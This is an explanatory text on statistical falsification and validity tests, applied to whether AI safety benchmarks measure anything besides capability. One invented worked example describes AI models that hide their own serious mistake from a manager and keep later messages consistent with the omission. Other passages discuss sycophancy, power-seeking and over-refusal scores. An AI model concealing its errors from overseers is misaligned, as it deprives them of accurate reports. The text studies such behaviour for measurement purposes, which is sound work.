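Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied how Chinese imports affected manufacturing employment in 722 US local labour markets. They used other rich countries' imports from China as an instrument for US imports from China. With the full set of adjustments, the instrument did not predict an earlier employment outcome (p = 0.593). Danieli and colleagues then found 52 usable controls in the study's own data, including past unemployment. A joint test of these controls gave p < 0.001.

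Deming (2014) used school admission lotteries to test whether estimates of school quality predict how much students learn. The original paper had no falsification test. Danieli and colleagues found no link between the instrument and earlier test scores (p = 0.686), but a joint test of 37 controls again gave p < 0.001. The control most strongly related to the instrument was the quality of the student's neighbourhood school, which Deming had built into the instrument without adjusting for it. Using the lottery result alone as the instrument solves the problem. The new estimates are less precise but do not contradict Deming's main conclusions.

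The reanalysis of Autor, Dorn and Hanson is harder to interpret. A linear test can fail because a relationship is curved, even if the instrument is valid. A test that allowed for curves found no problem (p = 1.000), but such tests perform poorly in small samples. The joint result casts doubt on the original analysis without showing whether the problem is the instrument or the linear model.

### When a pass means little

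A placebo test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a real problem. Eggers and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. Let p₀ be the chance that a sound design fails the test, and p₁ the chance that a flawed design fails it. After a pass,

odds that the design is sound = earlier odds × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

Suppose a sound design fails the test 5% of the time, and we initially think the design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A pass raises the probability that the design is sound from 50% to 83% if flawed designs fail 80% of the time, but only to 51% if they fail 10% of the time. The probability that a flawed design fails, p₁, is the test's power.

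Researchers also misread placebo tests by comparing significance instead of effects. Suppose the main estimate is 5 and the placebo estimate is 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the main estimate is significant. But if the two are independent, their difference is 2 with a standard error of 2.8, so the data are consistent with the same bias having produced both. Gelman (2018) warns that researchers often make this mistake and conclude that the main model is fine.

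Passing a falsification test can be even weaker evidence if the researcher chose the test after seeing the results. Researchers want their main result to be significant and their placebo results not to be. They can drop a failed test, change its specification until it passes, or wait until they have seen the results to decide which outcome is the placebo. Eggers and colleagues suggest registering the tests in advance. Keeping each placebo analysis as close as possible to the main one also gives researchers fewer choices to make.

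Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for signs of selective reporting in 377 papers from 11 journals. If every design were sound and authors reported every test, about 5% of placebo tests would be significant by chance. The average was 3.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 4.0%). The most damaging results are significant ones in the same direction as the main result. On average, these made up 1.3% of a paper's placebo tests, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance alone. Some designs must have real flaws, so the expected rates should be even higher. Authors may be leaving out failed tests, or journals may be rejecting papers that report them. Almost all of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported the design.

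Journals that reject every paper with a failed test will also reject good research. The median paper in this sample reported eight placebo tests. If the tests were independent, a sound design would fail at least one about a third of the time. Snyder and Zhuo (2018) refer to this risk in the subtitle of their study of nearly 30,000 published checks, *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process: Throwing out the Wheat with the Chaff*.

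Publishing only the studies that pass a placebo test can increase the average bias. Suppose a training programme has no effect, but trainees' earnings rise by $2,000 a year relative to a control group's both before and after it. A researcher measures the earnings gap between the groups in two years before the programme and one year after it. The placebo estimate is the change in the gap between the first two years, and the main estimate is the change between the last two. If each year's gap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $1,000, about 71% of studies will pass at the 5% level. The average bias is $2,000 across all the studies, but about $2,340 across those that pass. Studies tend to pass when random error lowers the trainees' measured relative earnings in the middle year, which hides the earlier rise and exaggerates the later one.

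### Equivalence tests

Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue that researchers should assume that a design is invalid until the data show otherwise. An ordinary placebo test starts by assuming that the placebo effect is zero, so a small, noisy study passes easily. A study passes an **equivalence test** only if the data show that the placebo effect is small.

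The researcher first chooses a margin M, the largest placebo effect that would be harmless. The design passes at the 5% level if both of these are true:

(M + estimate) / standard error > 1.645

(M − estimate) / standard error > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −M and +M.

Athey and Imbens illustrate this with a study of lottery players. Winning a large prize, worth about $20,000 a year on average, reduced later earnings by $5,740 a year. The placebo estimate, for earnings in the year before the win, was −$530 with a standard error of $780. An ordinary test does not detect a difference from zero, since −530/780 is only −0.68. With a margin of $2,000, the two equivalence statistics are 1.88 and 3.24, so the study passes the equivalence test. With a margin of $1,000, the study fails because the first statistic is only 0.60.

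The smallest margin at which the study passes is 530 + 1.645 × 780, or about $1,810. Researchers can report this figure when they have no good reason to choose a particular margin. It is about a third of the main effect, so a bias of that size would explain only part of the result. If the standard error had been $3,000, the study would have passed the ordinary test even more easily, but the smallest margin would have been about $5,470, nearly as large as the main effect.

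The same reasoning applies to correlations across AI models. The correlation of +0.12 between GPQA and AgentHarm safety came from 18 models, so its 90% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.5. The correlation is not significantly different from zero, but the interval is too wide to show that the true correlation is small.

Researchers do not always accept what an equivalence test implies. *Estimating population average treatment effects from experiments with noncompliance* (2019) compared people on Medicaid, US public health insurance for people with low incomes, in a randomised trial and in a national survey. An equivalence test could not rule out a large difference between the groups' adjusted outcomes, and an ordinary test did not find one. The paper concluded from these results that its estimates were free of several kinds of bias. A better reading is that the data were too imprecise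 to show whether the estimates were biased.

Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence tests a reasonable safeguard against treating a weak test as strong evidence, but they think it is more important for readers to check how likely a test was to detect a problem. An equivalence test cannot make imprecise data more informative, and a researcher can still choose a wide margin after seeing the result.

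## How do differential predictions separate rival explanations?

A differential prediction describes how the strength of an association will vary across several places, whereas a negative control predicts that the association will be absent in one place where the supposed cause cannot act. Two explanations may both imply an association but differ on where it is strong and where it is weak, so researchers measure it in several places and see which predicted pattern appears.

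If the flu vaccine explained the gap in deaths between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the gap should have been widest during flu season. If healthier people were getting vaccinated and their advantage faded over time, the gap should have narrowed steadily. The relative risk of death was 0.39 before the season, 0.56 during it and 0.74 after it, which fits the fading advantage, although a small vaccine effect could still be hidden in that trend.

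A differential prediction does not need any association to be exactly zero. This is useful when testing AI models because nearly every test score depends partly on ability, so it is hard to find a control that ability cannot affect.

### Making theories elaborate

When asked how observational studies could get from association to causation, Ronald Fisher replied, "Make your theories elaborate." The advice at first puzzled the statistician William Cochran, who heard it, because scientists usually try to keep theories simple. Lieberson and Horwich, in *Implication Analysis*, quote Cochran's later explanation that researchers should work out as many consequences of a hypothesis as they can, then check each one. Cox (2004) mentions assembling different types of evidence as one way to do this.

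Cochran used smoking as an example. If smoking kills people, death rates should depend on how much people smoke, how young they started and how long ago they quit. An inherited tendency both to smoke and to fall ill could explain why smokers die younger, but that alone would give no reason to expect quitting to help.

Rival explanations can also come from the details of an intervention. *Quasi-Experiments* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes a study of Canada's 1983 reform of its sexual assault law. Reports to the police rose after the reform, as lawmakers had intended. But the new law also covered more acts, for instance by allowing wives to charge their husbands. If the wider definition explained the rise, much of the increase should have come from cases in which the suspect was a husband or a woman. Those cases increased by only 5%, far too little to account for the rise.

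Timing can also separate explanations. From November 1989, US law required new alcohol containers to carry a warning about drinking in pregnancy. Old stock stayed on the shelves, so any effect should have been delayed. Among women at a Detroit clinic, awareness of the labels began to rise after four months, and drinking began to fall slightly faster after about seven months. This is modest evidence that the labels reduced drinking, because the theory predicted a delay but not its length, and drinking was already falling.

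Researchers who study interventions without random assignment often add a **nonequivalent dependent variable**, their name for a negative control outcome. The *Sustainment, Sustainability, and Spread Study (SSaSSy)*, a study of nursing homes, builds a differential prediction out of several such outcomes. Each team of staff works on residents' mobility, pain or behaviour, and the researchers have data on all three. Better staffing would tend to improve all three, but if the programme works, each outcome should improve most where teams work on it. An outcome that is simply easier to improve could not produce this pattern, because it would improve everywhere. The pattern could still be less clear if residents in less pain also move more.

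Results are often mixed. Lieberson and Horwich point out that researchers have no clear rule for what to do when one theory predicts better in one test and its rival predicts better in another. They recommend judging the quality of each piece of evidence before rejecting a theory. That is sensible, but it also lets researchers excuse any result they dislike, so they should write down their predictions and the weight they will give each test before they see the data.

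### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists use differential predictions to find out what a test measures. **Convergent validity** means that different ways of measuring the same property agree. **Discriminant validity** means that a test does not mainly measure some other property. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that a new test needs both, and that too high a correlation with a test of something else can invalidate it.

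They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in a **multitrait-multimethod matrix**. The invented example below has two traits, honesty and knowledge, and two methods, multiple-choice questions and conversations graded by an AI model. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which indicate how closely a test's results agree when it is repeated.

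| | Honesty, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Honesty, conversation | Knowledge, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.92) | | |
| Honesty, conversation | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, conversation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.88) |

Campbell and Fiske had four criteria:

1. Two measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero. Here the two honesty tests correlate at 0.45 and the two knowledge tests at 0.60.
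2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.25 and 0.30. They are.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.70 and 0.55. Honesty fails this. A model's score on the multiple-choice honesty test says more about its multiple-choice knowledge score than about its honesty in conversation.
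4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. This takes at least three traits to check.

Honesty and knowledge correlate at 0.70 when both tests are multiple-choice but at only 0.25 or 0.30 when the methods differ. If the tests are similarly reliable, that drop suggests a method effect. A researcher with only the two multiple-choice tests could not tell whether honest models know more or some models are good at multiple choice.

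Real matrices often look worse. Campbell and Fiske discuss one based on 57 people, who described their attitudes to their father, boss and peers in an interview and on a checklist. In the interview, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64. This is weak evidence of a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to father and peers correlated at 0.65, and peers are not authority figures. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10, so the two methods did not agree even when measuring the same attitude.

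A test of "social intelligence" failed in a similar way. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test that used a different kind of task. These results gave little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

What counts as a trait depends on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same data to treat comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and found some evidence for both. Similarly, a researcher studying honesty would try to remove the effect of skill at multiple choice, while one studying test formats would try to measure it. Researchers have built a matrix of this kind for 56 AI benchmarks.

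### Coston's test for algorithms

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion requires correlations that differ significantly from zero, but the other three compare correlations without testing whether the results could be due to chance. In a small sample, a correlation of 0.45 could easily exceed one of 0.30 by chance. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

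A law school might want an algorithm to identify applicants who will succeed. Success is hard to define, so the school uses stand-ins such as first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Coston calls these permissible proxies. An impermissible proxy is something the algorithm should not predict, such as race or gender. Since race may be correlated with grades, even a good algorithm may predict race to some extent. Coston therefore asks only that it predict the permissible proxies better than the impermissible ones.

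The test has three steps:

1. Use separate data to convert the algorithm's score into a probability for each outcome. This is calibration, and each outcome gets its own conversion.
2. Calculate a loss for each person and outcome, which is larger when the probability was further from what happened. Log loss, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result.
3. Compare the losses.

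**Loss discriminance** holds if

expected loss for the impermissible proxy > expected loss for permissible proxy j, for every j

With one permissible proxy, the test uses the difference between each person's two losses. With several, it ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank worse than it would by chance.

In Coston's test, as in an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that there is a problem. The test limits the chance of passing an invalid algorithm to 5%, but a valid algorithm can fail because the sample is too small. Suppose half of all algorithms are valid, and 60% of the valid ones and 95% of the invalid ones fail. Then only 61% of the algorithms that fail are invalid. Coston therefore labels a failure inconclusive and suggests that developers first collect more data, then reconsider what they are trying to predict if the algorithm still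 fails.

Coston tried the test on law school data, with a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed, even though its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with the three measures of success (0.14 to 0.21).

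Coston calibrates partly to stop differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but calibration does not fully prevent this, so the race result needs careful interpretation. The data code race as white or non-white, and 93% of people are white. After calibration, a score with no information about either outcome would give everyone a 93% probability of being white, for an average log loss of 0.25, and a 50% probability of above-median grades, for a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore seem better predicted.

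The AUC gives better evidence against the standard model. It is the probability that a score ranks a random person with an outcome above a random person without it, and it does not depend on the base rate. The AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 to 0.76 for the measures of success. The failure of the model trained to hide race is harder to interpret. Comparing each loss with the loss from a useless score would make the test more informative.

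Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed on both, though only narrowly on race, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the threshold, adjusted for running two tests, was 0.025. Even a pass would not have shown much, because re-arrest depends on policing as well as on crime. A score could predict re-arrest better than it predicts race and still be a poor measure of crime. The data also left out people who were never released. Testing discriminant validity does not replace testing convergent validity or using a sample that represents the people the score will be used on.

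### An AI example

Suppose more capable models deceive more often in an agent test. Each model runs a project, discovers that it has made a serious mistake, and has to report to a manager. It counts as deceptive if it leaves out the mistake and keeps its later messages consistent with the omission.

The disposition hypothesis is that all the models could do this, but the more capable ones are more willing to. The competence hypothesis is that the models are equally willing, but the weaker ones do not notice that there is anything to hide, or they contradict themselves later.

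Two more tests can help separate the hypotheses. The first is a neutral task of equal difficulty, in which the manager asks the model to leave a confidential item out of a client's report and keep later messages consistent with the omission. This takes similar skill but no dishonesty. The second is a comprehension quiz on what the manager knows and what would happen if the mistake came out. The results below are invented.

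| Correlation of capability with | Disposition predicts | Competence predicts | Result for 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate | Positive | Positive | 0.60 |
| Success on the neutral task | Near zero | About as high as for deception | 0.20 |
| Comprehension of the scenario | Near zero | Positive | 0.25 |

These results favour the disposition explanation. Correlations of 0.55 for the neutral task and 0.60 for comprehension would have favoured the competence explanation. If only comprehension had risen with capability, the results would have fit a narrower competence hypothesis, in which weaker models can hide a mistake but often do not identify a reason to.

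The neutral task has to be hard enough for models' scores to differ. If nearly every model succeeds, the scores cannot vary much with capability, and the results will look like disposition whichever explanation is true. Random error has the same effect. A task whose true correlation with capability is 0.60 will show a correlation of only 0.30 if its reliability is 0.25, because the error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability.

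### Comparing correlations on the same models

The next step is to check whether 0.60 and 0.20 differ by more than chance. Both correlations involve capability and come from the same models, so they are not independent. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, give a test for this case. It first transforms each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

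and then calculates

Z = (z₁ − z₂) × √((n − 3) / (2(1 − r₁₂)h))

Here n is the number of models and r₁₂ is the correlation between the deception rate and success on the neutral task. The correction h depends on m, the average of the two squared correlations:

h = (1 − fm)/(1 − m), where f = (1 − r₁₂)/(2(1 − m)), or 1 if that is smaller

Suppose r₁₂ is 0.30. The transformed correlations are 0.693 and 0.203, m is 0.20, and h is 1.14. This gives Z = 2.02 and a two-sided p-value of 0.04, so the difference is just significant.

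With 15 models and the same correlations, Z falls to 1.34 and the p-value for the difference rises to 0.18, even though the correlation of 0.60 would still be significant on its own (p = 0.02) and the correlation of 0.20 would not (p = 0.47). The free software *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs this significance test and others, including tests for correlations from separate groups. If the two correlations had come from separate panels of 30 models each, the p-value for the difference would have been 0.07, so giving both tests to the same models helps here.

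Meng and colleagues also show how to test a whole pattern at once. The researcher gives each transformed correlation a weight, with the weights adding up to zero. Disposition predicts a higher correlation for deception than for the other two tests, so suitable weights are 2, −1 and −1. Then

Z = (weighted sum of the z values) × √((n − 3) / (S(1 − r)h))

where S is the sum of the squared weights and r is the median correlation among the three tests. The correction h now uses r in place of r₁₂ and the average of all three squared correlations. If r is 0.30, Z is 2.24 and the p-value is 0.025. The weights have to come from the theory, because a researcher who picks them after seeing the correlations can make almost any pattern look significant.

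These p-values treat the models as independent, but models from one developer often share data and training methods. Thirty models from five developers therefore contain less information than thirty independent models would, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Why adjustment can leave a false association

Another approach is to adjust for comprehension and see whether capability still predicts deception. A **partial correlation** does this. For X and Y, adjusted for C, it is

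(r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²))

If comprehension fully explains the link, the partial correlation should be zero. But it will usually be zero only if the researchers measured comprehension without error.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, and they correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature lowers the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, lowers it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a false association 92% of the time.

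The same can happen with AI models. Suppose the competence hypothesis is true, and capability is related to deception only through comprehension. True comprehension correlates with capability at 0.8 and with deception at 0.7, so capability and deception correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The table shows what remains after adjusting for the quiz score.

| Reliability of the quiz | Partial correlation of capability and deception |
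|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.56 |

With a quiz of reliability 0.5, researchers would find a partial correlation of 0.39, which is statistically significant for 30 models. They might conclude that capable models are more willing to deceive, even though comprehension explained the whole association. Testing more models would make them more confident in this mistake. One of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples has 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time when reliability was 0.8, and 76% of the time when it was 0.4.

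This problem is smaller when the confounder is weakly related to one of the variables. For example, GPQA accuracy barely predicted AgentHarm safety, so leftover differences in knowledge probably explain little of Wang and colleagues' adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety.

A longer quiz is more reliable. For example, six equally good questions with a reliability of 0.4 each make a quiz with a reliability of 0.8. Researchers can also correct for the remaining error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend doing this with structural equation models, which estimate the relationships between the underlying properties while allowing for measurement error. In the simplest version, researchers divide each correlation with the quiz by the square root of the quiz's reliability before calculating the partial correlation. At a reliability of 0.5, this turns the observed 0.57 and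 0.49 back into 0.8 and 0.7, and the false association disappears. But if the researchers wrongly believe that the reliability is 0.7, a partial correlation of 0.27 remains, so they should report the result for a range of plausible reliabilities.

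## Do safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability?

Before 2024, researchers rarely checked whether a new safety benchmark ranked AI models differently from an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues ran this check on dozens of benchmarks, and used the term **safetywashing** for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their results are partly out of date, because the main panel consisted of 26 open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3 70B, and today's models are far more capable. But several comparisons in their data work like negative controls, and later researchers have repeated some of them on newer models.

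Their capability score comes from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, reading and mathematics. They rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j. The weights are the first principal component. Of all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, this is the set that spreads the models out the most, and it gives more weight to benchmarks that rise and fall with the others. This single score captured 73.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. It ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The units mean nothing outside the panel, but only the order matters for a rank correlation.

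The table shows some of the capability correlations. Base models have only learned to predict text, while chat models have had further training to answer users.

| Benchmark | A higher safety score means that the model more often… | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises the accepted moral judgement | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | picks the truth over a common misconception | 0.70 | 0.81 |
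| Sycophancy | avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | gets questions about hazardous biology wrong | −0.93 | −0.88 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | gives a safe response to a request for help with a cyberattack | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The sign of each correlation depends on how the benchmark is scored. More capable models answer more WMDP questions correctly, and the correlation is negative only because a higher safety score means less hazardous knowledge. This does not establish whether that knowledge makes a model dangerous in practice. The sycophancy correlation means more capable models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, a trend with several possible explanations.

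For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.74 on average, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with the capability score about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

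Benchmark scores can have a high rank correlation with capability even when they barely differ between models. If ten models scored 90.1, 90.2 and so on up to 91.0, in order of capability, the correlation would be 1, but a developer could hardly advertise the gain as progress. The paper made an exception for benchmarks with a high correlation and a low slope but didn't explain it in detail. adamk, a co-author, later wrote that the variance of scores across models would describe these cases more naturally.

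### Comparisons that work like controls

BBQ, a test of social bias, asks multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous version, the passage gives too little information to answer the question, so the correct choice is that the answer can't be determined. The disambiguated version adds facts that settle the question. Among chat models, the correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous version and +0.77 for the disambiguated one. The two versions have the same topics and format, so the ambiguous version cannot mainly measure general skill at multiple choice. The disambiguated version seems to be mostly a reading test. BBQ's creators included it only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

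AdvGLUE is meant to measure robustness to attack. It takes questions from GLUE, a set of ordinary language tasks, and adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences designed to fool older models. GLUE contains no attacks, so it can serve as a negative control outcome for AdvGLUE. GLUE scores had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, compared with 0.66 for AdvGLUE, and AdvGLUE had the higher correlation on five of the six component tasks. The attacks evidently did little to separate robustness from ordinary language ability.

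A version with stronger attacks, AdvGLUE++, had a correlation of 0.46. This may be a real improvement, but 26 models are too few to be sure. If scores on GLUE and AdvGLUE++ correlate at 0.7, the test by Meng and colleagues gives a p-value of about 0.23 for the difference.

The clearest comparison concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. The algebra is simplest if we look only at the answer the model chooses. Suppose it chooses answers with confidence c, and a share p of them are correct. The average squared gap is

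p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second term, called refinement, does not depend on confidence, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Averaging their sum over all confidence levels gives the Brier score.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 (calibration error) + 0.24 (outcome variance) = 0.24. Another model is always 99% confident but is right 90% of the time, so its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second model gets a better score on a measure of calibration because it is more accurate, even though it is worse calibrated.

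RMS calibration error avoids this by averaging only the first term and taking the square root. Ren and colleagues compared both measures with accuracy on MMLU, reversing them so that higher meant better. Accuracy correlated with the Brier score at 0.96 and with RMS calibration error at 0.20. Both measures used the same models, questions and answers, so the difference must come from their formulas. On two other sets of questions, accuracy correlated more strongly with RMS calibration error, at 0.39 and 0.48. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays roughly constant.

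Scoring also affected the results for TruthfulQA. When chat models wrote their own answers and an AI judge scored only whether they were true, the correlation with capability fell from 0.81 to 0.33. This scoring counts "I have no comment" as truthful. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. In base models, the correlation was higher for truth alone (0.75) than for truth and informativeness together (0.50). Claims about whether truthfulness improves with capability therefore need to specify both the scoring and the kind of model.

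### How the published version differs

The preprint by Ren and colleagues mostly treats a benchmark's high correlation with capability as a warning that developers could misrepresent their progress. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, is mainly about how safety researchers should spend their time, and it uses the word "safetywashing" only in its title. It draws on the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform other methods.

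The conference paper treats it as good news if a benchmark measures a real safety property and scores on it improve with capability, because bigger models may largely solve the problem without extra work. It therefore recommends working on benchmarks with low capability correlations and looking for training methods that raise those correlations. The preprint makes some of the same points, but late in its discussion.

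The two versions also classify GPQA differently. The preprint counts it as a safety benchmark because its creators hoped it would help researchers study how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA and capability. The conference paper uses GPQA as one of the 14 benchmarks in its capability score.

The preprint and the conference paper differ more seriously on MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to measure power-seeking and harmful behaviour. Its three capability correlations for chat models run from −0.46 to −0.53 in the preprint and from +0.46 to +0.55 in the conference paper. One version includes 26 chat models and the other 22, but that small difference is unlikely to reverse the signs while leaving the magnitudes almost unchanged. One version probably has the scale backwards. The conference paper concludes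 that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable, but the preprint's figures imply the opposite.

The correlation for ambiguous BBQ also changes sign, from −0.37 to +0.29, although both values are far below the correlation for the disambiguated version. A positive control could catch reversed scales. For example, researchers could score a program that always takes the most harmful option and check that it gets the lowest safety score.

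The conference paper also splits the capability score into parts. The safety score on WMDP's biology questions correlated with general knowledge at −0.95 and with mathematics at −0.69. Hazardous knowledge is therefore more strongly correlated with general knowledge than with mathematical skill, as we would expect if WMDP measures knowledge. AdvGLUE correlated with knowledge at 0.71 and with mathematics at 0.37. A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can therefore be strong or fairly weak, depending on which abilities the capability score includes.

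### A matrix of 56 benchmarks

A correlation with capability can show that a safety test overlaps with ability, but it can't show whether the test agrees with other tests of the same safety property. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined both questions by adapting Campbell and Fiske's matrix. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, based mainly on how its creators described it.

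They first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. The best models scored barely higher than the median model on four of them. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier large study, apparently because the scores depended on the format of the answer. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two. Forty-seven models scored zero on those questions.

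Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability tests than for safety tests. But a capability test's label hardly mattered. With summarisation tests excluded, reasoning and knowledge tests correlated as strongly with each other as with tests of their own kind.

Refusal, bias and safety-detection tests often had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same kind. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more with capability tests than with tests of other safety properties (an average difference of 0.04, ignoring signs). Many safety tests therefore measure something besides capability, but tests with the same label often measure different things.

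Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions on 37 of the benchmarks. They used a standard model from educational testing:

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here θₘ is the model's level of some underlying trait and bᵢ is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single trait for both and once with a separate trait for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted the hidden answers better. The table shows how much the AUC rose when each benchmark had its own trait. A small gain means one trait describes both benchmarks almost as well as two.

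| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, ethics tests are as close to capability tests as capability tests are to each other. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' result for the ETHICS benchmark.

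Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal, so safety scores on the two kinds of test correlate at −0.42. A single trait cannot represent an inverse relationship unless researchers first reverse one of the scores, as Desai and colleagues did for unsafe behaviour. Some of the large gain in the table could therefore come from one general tendency to refuse, which raises scores on one kind of test and lowers them on the other.

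### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

Desai and colleagues then asked whether particular benchmarks belonged under another label. Their relabelling statistic is

average |ρ| with tests under the proposed label − average |ρ| with other tests under the current label

Relabelling accuracy on BBQ from bias to reasoning gave a value of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), where a positive value favours the new label. This matters because developers rely on BBQ. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Desai and colleagues' survey of commercial releases up to March 2026.

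They suggest that a model may choose a stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question because it reasons poorly, not because it is biased. But their accuracy figure averages the ambiguous and disambiguated versions, and Ren and colleagues found that accuracy correlates with capability mainly on the disambiguated version. The link with reasoning may therefore come mostly from that version. Running the relabelling test on each version separately would show whether it does.

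The statistic can also be positive because the tests in the current group agree poorly with one another. Bias tests agree so poorly that one can look misplaced even without a very strong link to reasoning.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, gives models facts about a person, such as age, education, race and sex, and asks them to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores them on whether their predictions differ between groups. Moving it from bias to knowledge gave a statistic of 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). Its scores correlated negatively with knowledge, perhaps because models that know more about real inequality reproduce it in their predictions. A bias test can therefore depend on knowledge even when knowledge lowers the score.

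Desai and colleagues used OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, as a negative control to check that their method does not move every safety benchmark to a capability label. Relabeling it as a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension gave values between −0.62 and −0.52, so the method correctly kept its original label. But this was an easy case, because the other over-refusal tests in the comparison have the same format as OR-Bench and used the same AI judge, which could be enough to keep them together. A multiple-choice safety test with an undisputed label would have been a harder control.

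The BBQ result was similar for older and newer models, at 0.12 for the 27 released before October 2024 and 0.18 for the 26 released later. The OR-Bench values were negative in both groups, at −0.38 and −0.36, but with fewer models in each group, the intervals included zero.

### Does the scoring format matter more than the subject?

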